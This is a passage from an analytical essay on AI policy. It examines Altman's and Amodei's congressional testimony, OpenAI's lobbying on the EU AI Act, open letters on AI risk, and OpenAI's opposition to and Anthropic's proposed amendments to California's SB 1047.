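Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee ten weeks after Altman. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply the steps in making these weapons that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic found that the models of the day could supply some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two or three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

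Amodei therefore asked Congress for a law requiring new models to pass a battery of safety tests, at regular points during training and again before release. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House a few days earlier to do this kind of testing, but the law would make it compulsory and make passing a condition of release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, oversee the process.

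Amodei also accepted that such a law might slow his own company. He wrote that rigorous standards could bring a "substantial slowdown in AI development", which "may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped that companies would compete to meet the standards first. He wanted tighter control over chips, chipmaking equipment and the models themselves to keep rivals abroad from overtaking American companies in the meantime. Together, these measures address both halves of the labs' predicament, because the standards would restrain every company at home and the controls would hold back those that American law can't reach.

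His proposal was weaker on enforcement. He didn't ask for licensing or name a penalty for companies that released a model without passing the tests, and NIST sets standards but does not punish anyone. He also left unclear which models the law should cover, referring in one place to "new and more powerful models" and in another to all models. He admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, so nobody could yet say exactly what passing would involve. Enforcement came up again a year later, when Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047.

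### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union was already drafting its own law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties such as documentation and human oversight on the high-risk ones. On 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate appearance, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He explained that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high risk, and that there were technical limits to OpenAI's ability to comply. He considered the draft over-regulation. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

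Altman withdrew the threat but not the objection. A company that can't meet a requirement should tell legislators so, preferably before they vote. Still, the remark is in tension with his testimony in Washington, where he agreed that a regulator should be able to shut a company down. A company that says it may shut down its own service unless the rules are workable is using the prospect of a shutdown to pressure the regulator.

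In June 2023, *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, citing documents obtained from the European Commission. In a September 2022 paper sent to officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed wording that might have classed all general-purpose systems as high-risk. *TIME* found that several of OpenAI's suggestions matched later changes to the text. The version the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, though it gave their developers some separate duties.

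OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its views and that it drew on its experience of releasing GPT-3 safely when commenting on the draft. It also said it supported the EU's aim of making AI tools safe.

This episode is less damaging to OpenAI than the headlines suggested. The lobbying took place eight months before Altman's testimony, so he was not going back on anything he had told the Senate. The two positions are also compatible, since he told Hirono that he did not want licences for the models of 2023, and GPT-3 was weaker than those. But when OpenAI had an actual draft to respond to, it privately asked for a narrower law on behalf of its own product. It is hard to tell from such a case whether a company objects to bad drafting or to being covered at all.

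### Prior approval becomes "disastrous"

Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025 is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2023. When senators on the Commerce Committee asked how requiring the government to approve models in advance would affect America's chances in the global AI race, he said it would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He did want "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift in posture, as Altman and three other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

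Altman had also told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, with an agency to ensure compliance. Under most designs, that amounts to prior approval of each model, so the two appearances are hard to reconcile by distinguishing such approval from a licence for a company.

A duty to promote good regulation can't require a lab to keep promoting a rule that it now thinks would do harm. An honest change of view differs from a call the lab never meant to be bound by mainly in that the lab can say what it has learned and, if the original danger remains, looks for another way to deal with it.

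The reason Altman gave in 2025 was international competition, which he already knew about in 2023. When Welch asked him in 2023 about the perils of creating an agency, he first named the risk of slowing American industry so much that China or someone else pulled ahead, but he still supported licensing. He could reply that the competition had since become much closer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came near OpenAI's best on several standard tests, which was evidence of this and a fair reason to give the danger more weight.

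The closer race with China is a weaker reason for dropping the tests. In 2023 Altman had told Senator Richard Durbin that the United States could use its power over the chip supply to get other countries to adopt common standards, and a closer race makes that part of his plan more urgent. Evidence of danger from the models themselves was also growing. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote in a safety report on its Deep Research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Help with *novel* biological agents was one of the two thresholds Altman had offered Ossoff, so the systems he had wanted to license were getting closer when he turned against prior approval.

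The audience had changed as well. Tech Brew pointed out that a different party was in power. A company that favours licensing when senators like the idea, and a light touch when they don't, may be telling each committee what it wants to hear, but this is unproven. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry who sat beside Altman in 2023, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person. Marcus may well have been right, but Altman could have been sincere about the danger without being firmly committed to any particular remedy.

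His condition that regulation must not slow "us" down is a bigger problem for premise 4 than his motives. If he meant OpenAI, or the American labs together, he was ruling out the kind of law that would slow the race between them. If he meant the United States against China, his worry makes more sense, since an American law would not bind China. The law could then take effect when other countries accept similar ones, or come with the chip controls Amodei asked for.

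A duty to promote an arrangement also lasts until the arrangement exists or is no longer needed. By May 2025, Congress had passed no licensing law and the danger remained, so Altman's 2023 call for licensing could not have fulfilled OpenAI's share of that duty, even if he was entirely sincere.

### Three open letters

Unlike testimony, an open letter allows no follow-up questions. Its organisers also want as many signatures as possible, which encourages them to leave out whatever might put people off signing.

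The open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 is an exception. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. Marcus, one of the signatories, told the Senate that about 27,000 people had signed by May.

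The pause would have affected signatories differently. A philosophy professor gave up nothing by signing, because he was not going to train a rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk also signed, and he had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. When he introduced the company that July, he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Labs usually make this argument, and he may have believed it. He still gave up very little by signing, because a company only a few weeks old was unlikely to train anything stronger than GPT-4 within six months. The pause would have held back xAI's competitors while it caught up.

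Signatures are poor evidence of what people will do, or even of what they want. Altman did not sign the letter. He told Senator Josh Hawley that "the frame of the letter is wrong" because what matters is whether a model passes audits and safety standards, and he wondered what everyone would do when the six months were over. But he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. So the head of the leading lab described conduct close to what the letter requested for that half-year, while one of the letter's best-known signatories was setting up a new lab. Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would have restricted the release of systems to 100 million people without outside review, but left research alone.

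The second letter was a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. In doing so, they endorsed a view of how serious the risk is but did not commit to any action. Amodei described the letter more mildly to the Senate two months later, saying that it presented these risks as a challenge that humanity should not neglect. None of the three would contradict the letter by opposing a bill, since a person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a given bill is badly written.

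A chief executive who has signed the statement can't easily tell a legislature later that catastrophic risk is science fiction, and has to argue about the remedy instead.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on pacing tools. Neither company promised to slow down by endorsing it, and the government would do most of what the employees asked for. The letter is still useful, because tools that made a slowdown visible would let labs in the assurance game trust one another enough to hold back. Endorsing it is a modest contribution to this, and a lab that wanted to do more could offer its own data centres for testing the tools.

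### A test of content

These calls differ in whether they are specific enough to check a later bill against. A call that specific has to name a duty, a threshold for who it applies to, an enforcer, and a penalty.

| Call | Duty | Threshold | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's answers to senators, May 2023 | Hold a licence, pass safety tests, accept audits | Computing power or, preferably, dangerous capabilities | A new agency | Loss of the licence |
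| Altman's written testimony, May 2023 | Hold a licence or register, test before release | "Crucial" capabilities, with no definition | None named | None named |
| Amodei's written testimony, July 2023 | Pass safety tests during training and before release | Not settled | NIST | None named |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training for at least six months | More powerful than GPT-4 | Governments, if labs refuse | None named |
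| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | For government, to support work on pacing tools | None | None | None |

The test is whether a reasonable person, given the call and a later bill, could tell if the bill was the sort of thing the lab had in mind. A lab can meet it without drafting a statute. A bill that set up a licensing agency for the most capable models would plainly have been what Altman described to Kennedy. A bill that let developers write their own safety plans, with no licence and no government approval, would have demanded less than he described. He could still have objected that a state was the wrong body to pass it or that it covered the wrong companies, but it would have been harder for him to object that it was too strict.

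"Pacing the Frontier" does better on this than its row suggests. Its signatories were asking for work that has to come before a rule, so it would be odd to expect a penalty. Anyone could recognise a bill that paid for such work. The extinction statement fails completely, because any AI bill might count as treating extinction as a priority. So might the absence of a bill, if the signatory thought companies would handle the matter better alone.

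A lab can pass this test and then abandon what it asked for, as Altman did. A specific call is valuable because other people can notice the reversal. Unfortunately, this means critics can point to a reversal by an executive who was precise, but not by one who only ever said that AI needs thoughtful guardrails. If they attack the first and ignore the second, every lab will learn to be vague. Altman deserves some credit for answering Kennedy and Ossoff so plainly, and those answers are why his later testimony looks so bad.

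### What a general call can achieve

The best case for general calls is that legislators must hear of a danger and take it seriously before they can vote on a bill about it. A company that warns about its own product is more persuasive than a campaigner who has never built one. Durbin remarked at the 2023 hearing that he couldn't recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Industry opposition is one of the usual reasons bills fail, so a senator who hears the leading company ask for rules has less to fear from proposing some.

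The events of 2023 fit this account reasonably well. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Durbin, Graham, Welch and Senator Cory Booker supported a new federal agency at the hearing, as Altman did in his testimony. In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had run the hearing together, outlined a law that would create a licensing system run by an independent body. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it stayed in force until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

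It is less clear how much of this the labs caused. Hawley said at the hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. ChatGPT's popularity accounted for much of Congress's interest, and would have done so without Altman's testimony. That interest did not quickly lead to law. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress, and three and a half years later there was still no binding federal statute.

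Labs also had a defensible reason to keep their calls for regulation general in 2023. If nobody knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, as Amodei more or less admitted, a precise standard would have been a guess. Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, and many people would have suspected it if OpenAI had arrived with a finished bill. It was reasonable for a lab to describe the danger, suggest a rough remedy and leave the drafting to elected legislators.

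That excuse weakens once legislators have drafted text. A lab can then say which parts it supports and propose better wording for the rest. If it only repeats that it favours regulation, it commits itself to nothing. Hawley gave the witnesses a smaller version of this test in 2023, when he proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible in federal court. Altman first asked whether people couldn't do that already. He then said that clearer laws on consumer protection would definitely be a good thing, which left it unclear whether he supported the right to sue.

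Blumenthal told the witnesses that many industries come to Congress and say "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and that in practice they dislike every rule. He added that he sensed something more genuine this time. Less than nine months later, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, which gave the labs specific rules to support or oppose.

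## Opposing a particular bill: OpenAI and SB 1047

SB 1047 required less of developers than Altman had proposed to Senator Kennedy in 2023. It created no licence that a regulator could revoke, and it let each company write its own safety plan. OpenAI still opposed the bill, mainly because it thought Congress, not California, should make the rules. Whether that objection was fair depends on what the bill would have done and what OpenAI offered instead.

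### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Modified versions of these models also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation counts every year, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million threshold.

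The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

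Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan for preventing critical harm. The SSP had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. It also had to assess the model before release and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled, so a developer that let anyone download its model did not need a way to shut down the downloaded copies.

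From 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. Employees could have taken their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not have punished them for it, even if the danger they reported broke no law.

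The Attorney General could sue a developer that violated the bill. If the violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill also provided for a form of pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise or stop a developer before any harm has occurred. The Attorney General could use it to ask a court to order a company to stop violating the bill.

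A court could compare a developer's SSP with those of companies that had similarly powerful models when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A lab that let its safety work fall below its rivals' would therefore have weakened its defence in court. This would have given labs a modest but real reason not to cut corners in a race.

### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the non-profit whose statement on extinction Altman had signed the year before. The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee's analysis called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. Trade groups,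 including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill.

In mid-August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill, adopting several changes that Anthropic had requested. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate approved the amended version on 29 August. Wiener's office reported the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), while Wikipedia's entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

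Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that it might give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

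Newsom's point about size is a better argument for a wider law than for no law. The bill left out smaller models to spare start-ups, and the Assembly had been told in June that models above the threshold were not yet known to exist. His point also counts against Altman's suggestion to Senator Ossoff that computing power was the easiest way to set a threshold. Newsom was not against regulating AI in general. An industry lawyer told Roll Call (2024) that Newsom had signed 17 other AI-related bills, including ones on deepfakes and data transparency.

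In the same message, Newsom disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He therefore rejected OpenAI's main argument, although his veto gave the company the result it wanted.

### OpenAI's letter of 21 August

OpenAI made that argument a week before the Assembly vote, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill but supported its aim of safe development, and thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion.

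1. The gravest risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons, are matters of national security.
2. The federal government should handle national security, because it has the expertise and can deal with other countries.
3. State rules would spread scarce experts too thinly, create a patchwork of laws, and drive talent out of California.
4. The White House and Congress are already addressing the risks.
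5. So SB 1047 should fail, and federal rules should govern frontier models.

This is fairly consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked the US Senate for a federal agency. OpenAI's preference for federal rules predated the state bill.

The claim about national security is true of the weapons the bill mentioned, but less clearly true of its other subjects. If a model committed a huge fraud on its own, that would be a matter for Californian prosecutors as much as for the Pentagon. The bill required companies to plan, test and report, much as states already require of factories that handle dangerous chemicals, and it gave California no military or intelligence work. Wiener replied that such testing could only strengthen national security, and cited endorsements from retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and former assistant secretary of defence Andrew Weber.

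Kwon's argument that the federal government is better placed to regulate frontier models was stronger. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, gave specific reasons for the same view in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They wrote that a developer could release a model in another state and Californians could still get it over the internet, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries about AI.

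But this shows only that a good federal law would be better than a good state law. In August 2024 there was no such federal law, so the immediate choice was between SB 1047 and nothing. The bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it or where its duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and it directed developers to consider guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. A lab that wanted federal rules could have supported it as a stopgap.

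OpenAI could answer that stopgaps tend to last. Once companies have built their compliance departments around a state law, Congress may see less need to act, and a poor first law may become the model for others. But a company that has to comply with state laws also has more reason to press Congress for a single national one. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would bring those laws under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is hard to tell which effect is larger, but state action has not stopped Congress from considering federal bills.

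### Scattered experts, departing engineers and slower innovation

The patchwork Kwon worried about did not exist yet, since SB 1047 would have been the first state law of its kind. His point about experts has some merit, because few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The bill would have created a board of only nine members, but the annual audits the bill required would have needed many more people. A federal law with audits would have needed them too, so his point is partly an objection to auditing in general.

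He gave no estimate of how many engineers or companies would leave California. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument", because the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever its headquarters were. OpenAI could not have avoided the bill by moving to Texas. Wiener added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law, and it had not come true.

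Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised a more plausible version of the fear in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She warned that companies might not release some models in California, noting that Meta had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. A company can avoid a state's law by giving up its customers there. But leaving California would be expensive, because it has a very large market and, by Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

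Kwon also objected that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation". This is an awkward objection for a company if it also believes that competition forces labs to move too fast. SB 1047 would have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI alike if they trained large enough models and did business in California, though not to a Chinese lab that stayed out of the state. Delay caused by pointless paperwork would have helped nobody, but Kwon didn't distinguish it from delay for safety testing, which is the purpose of a common rule.

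### What Wiener's reply gets right

Wiener's best-known response was that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the SSPs and the enforcement powers of the Attorney General and the new board only to argue that such matters should be left to the federal government. He did not say, for example, that 72 hours was too short for an incident report or that the penalties were too high.

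Other opponents made specific objections. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the shutdown requirements, the rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and what it called liability "regardless of culpability". The last complaint doesn't quite fit the final text, because the bill's central duties were to take reasonable care and avoid unreasonable risks. Still, Wiener could rebut a complaint that specific or amend the bill to address it.

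He went too far when he added that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that the bill's core provisions were reasonable, since a company can leave a provision out of a short letter without agreeing to it. But he was right that OpenAI had publicly promised to run safety tests of the kind the bill required.

Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, developed that point the next day. Saunders had worked on the company's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted it to build AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) argued that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They thought the main difference was that SB 1047 would make companies show the public that they were keeping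 their promises, and would hold them accountable if they weren't.

If they are right, either OpenAI was already doing most of what the bill required and compliance should have been cheap, or compliance would have been expensive because OpenAI was not doing those things. OpenAI's best defense is that the cost would have come from lawsuits and unclear wording, not from safety work. ThePrint reports that it did complain about an uncertain legal environment. That concern is reasonable, but it calls for clearer wording, and Kwon's letter proposed none.

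Saunders and Kokotajlo also called the fear of an exodus "contrived", since OpenAI had raised the prospect of leaving Europe over the AI Act and then stayed. They quoted a remark by Altman, taken from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". This point is weaker, because some regulation is bad and no sensible company could keep such a promise. The pair were also disappointed former employees who couldn't show that OpenAI's complaints were in bad faith. But most of their letter doesn't depend on that accusation, and anyone can check its claims about SB 1047 against the bill's text.

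### The federal measures OpenAI named

The letter's case for waiting depended on the prospect of federal action. Kwon cited the voluntary commitments of July 2023, President Biden's executive order, and "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". He named three that OpenAI supported. Two of them did not address catastrophic risk. The CREATE AI Act was meant to give more researchers access to computing power and data, and the NSF AI Education Act to train workers and teach students about AI.

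The third, S. 4178, is the only serious candidate. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have written the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into law. The institute would have developed tests and guidelines and evaluated models using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. The title of the relevant part of the bill begins with the word "voluntary". Supporters promoted the bill largely as a way to keep the United States ahead in what the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI* called "the global race to develop artificial intelligence".

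The table compares it with SB 1047 and a June 2026 federal draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (2024) | S. 4178 (2024) | House draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Compulsory, with a redacted version published | None required | Compulsory and published |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Tests with companies that cooperate | Audit every six months |
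| Penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a violation before harm | Court order | None | Not specified in the report |

S. 4178 was still worth supporting. In 2024 nobody had reliable tests for many dangerous capabilities, and an institute that developed them would have helped any later regulator. SB 1047 required developers to consider that institute's guidance, so the two bills complemented each other, and supporting one was no reason to oppose the other. The 2026 draft is a federal measure comparable in strength to SB 1047, and OpenAI could have asked Congress for something similar in 2024.

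The executive order was stronger than S. 4178 in that it made reporting compulsory. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal this one. Trump revoked it less than four months after Newsom's veto.

### Whether Congress would act in time

Anthropic also wrote to California's government on 21 August, but reached a different conclusion about federal regulation. Anthropic (2024) agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to deal with these risks, but was concerned that congressional action "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time", since serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. It also didn't expect companies to address the risks unprompted, because it thought the market was least likely to deal well with catastrophic risks on its own.

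More than two years of that window have now passed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren praised him and said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". S. 4178 did not advance beyond a committee report. The U.S. Senate record lists its last action on 18 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

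Congress has since passed some AI measures. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence act of December 2025 included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems. But by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law that put safety duties on frontier developers. Senate negotiators wanted to go further in September 2026, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

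When Kwon wrote OpenAI's letter in August 2024, he could not have known how slowly Congress would move. But Anthropic saw the risk of delay that same day, with much the same information, and Wiener had been warning about it for months. A company that asks a state to wait for Congress should say how long to wait and what the state should do if Congress does not act. In the letter, OpenAI left issues such as deepfakes, hiring bias and data centres to the states, but did not say how frontier risks should be handled if Congress failed to act.

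### Opponents with other reasons

Many opponents of SB 1047 had no frontier lab to protect. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on standards and tests that didn't yet exist. She thought it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. After the August amendments, she and Anna Eshoo acknowledged the improvements and said they would support the bill's whistleblower protections, public reporting, and proposed public computing cluster, but they still opposed the rest. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons.

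Lofgren and Eshoo had also defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, which makes their view that frontier AI was an exception more credible.

Many others worried about the effect on open models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and change the model. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies, including some with their safeguards removed, from causing critical harm. Roll Call reports that eight members of Congress, including Lofgren and Eshoo, told Newsom it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that companies would stop sharing models that universities and small firms depend on. Her point about universities holds even though she had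 recently co-founded an AI company.

Wiener's side could answer part of this, because the bill asked for reasonable care, not complete control, and start-ups below the threshold had no duties as developers. But a large company might still have stopped publishing its models as a precaution, and that would have hurt people the bill didn't regulate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, weighed these drawbacks differently and supported the bill.

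A cross-party coalition made a broader objection. Its letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), argued that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate how companies develop models. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that more than 100 start-ups had taken a similar view in June, in a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator that wanted responsibility to fall on the people who misuse models. Holding misusers responsible works well for fraud, where the police can arrest the fraudster afterwards, but less well for a biological attack that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes too late.

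ThePrint reports that two other large developers, Google and Meta, sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta released its main models for download, so the rules on modified copies mattered more to it than to OpenAI. Musk supported the bill, writing on X on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. His support meant more than his signature on the pause letter, since SB 1047 could have bound xAI for years. It could also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

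### When opposing a bill fits a sincere call

A lab that calls for regulation doesn't have to support every bill. Some bills would do more harm than good, and a lab that backed one would fail in its duty to promote a good rule. But a lab that really wants a rule should oppose a bill differently from a company that wants none.

A lab's objections to a bill should be specific enough for the bill's author to act on. Lofgren's complaint about modified copies passes this test, because Wiener could have changed the clause. He could have met Kwon's main objection only by withdrawing the bill. That objection could still be legitimate, since a state can be the wrong body to pass a law. But a lab that objects to any state law on the subject has to rely much more heavily on the alternative it proposes.

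The alternative should be of comparable strength. It should bind the same companies, deal with the same dangers and have some means of enforcement, though its clauses can differ. It also needs a reasonable chance of passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state bill would remove 10 units of risk and has a 60 per cent chance of becoming law, while a federal bill would remove 20 but has a 10 per cent chance. The state bill would remove 6 units on average and the federal bill 2. A lab that opposes the state bill for the sake of the federal one gives up more expected risk reduction than it gains, unless the state bill would seriously hurt the federal one's chances. S. 4178 was more likely to pass than a strict federal law, but it contained no duties for developers.

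Finally, the lab should work at least as hard to pass the alternative as it worked against the bill. OpenAI deserves credit for endorsing S. 4178 and the other two federal bills, but none of them would have required it to do anything, so it gave up very little by endorsing them. Its letter would have been far more convincing if Kwon had asked Congress to require safety plans, audits and penalties, and had promised to support a state law if Congress did not act by a certain date.

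These conditions allow for urgency. A lab that discovers a serious flaw a week before a vote may have to oppose a bill before it has an alternative ready. But if the bill fails, the danger that led the lab to call for regulation remains, so the lab then has to help produce a better one.

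## Seeking to amend a bill: Anthropic and SB 1047

Anthropic criticised SB 1047 in enough detail for Wiener to act on, and he adopted many of the changes it wanted. This made Anthropic more useful to him than OpenAI, but it also makes Anthropic's conduct harder to judge, because a company that asks for amendments will say it is improving a bill even if it is weakening it.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

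On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The company refused to support the bill as it stood. It promised its support if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic accepted much of the thinking behind the bill. It wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so the law should create some. It had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two product launches, and thought such a policy was a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million training a model. It therefore wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". Every frontier developer should have a plan like the bill's safety and security protocol, the public should get honest information about the plan, and the developer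 should have a reason to make it work.

The disagreement was about how the state should supply that reason. Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July, an SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance that developers had to consider. From 2026, the Attorney General could seek the bill's full penalties for any violation, even one that had hurt no one. Anthropic wanted to cut back this pre-harm enforcement more than anything else in the bill.

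Under Anthropic's alternative, a developer would still have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not prescribe its contents. The state could act before any harm occurred if a developer had no SSP, failed to carry out its own, or made false statements about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the SSP would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor SSP had contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause it.

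Anthropic defended that last part by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer responsible, because it has no realistic way to stop him. But a company can train an AI model to refuse, so it ought to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. This was a substantial offer from an AI company, since technology companies usually resist liability for what their customers do.

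### Why it wanted the state to wait

Anthropic's main reason for preferring liability to detailed rules was that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its own safety policy was the first of its kind and less than a year old. Amodei and other company leaders had spent months drafting it, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. An agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably make more mistakes. Anthropic worried that detailed rules would lock the whole industry into poor tests. It thought liability would leave each company free to change its methods and give it a reason to choose ones that worked.

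This is a good argument against putting a particular test into law in 2024. It is less persuasive against the July text, which mostly required developers to choose adequate tests themselves. They would have had to consider the Division's guidance but not to follow it. Anthropic could fairly reply that ignoring the guidance would have been risky in court, because the Division was also supposed to propose model jury instructions for cases under the bill.

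The July text also left some time for learning, since its fines would not have applied until 2026 and its annual audits would not have started until 2028. Anthropic thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, so the state would have been building expertise at about the right time. But the company also thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. If both estimates were right, serious misuse could come before the rules were ready, especially since agencies take time to hire people.

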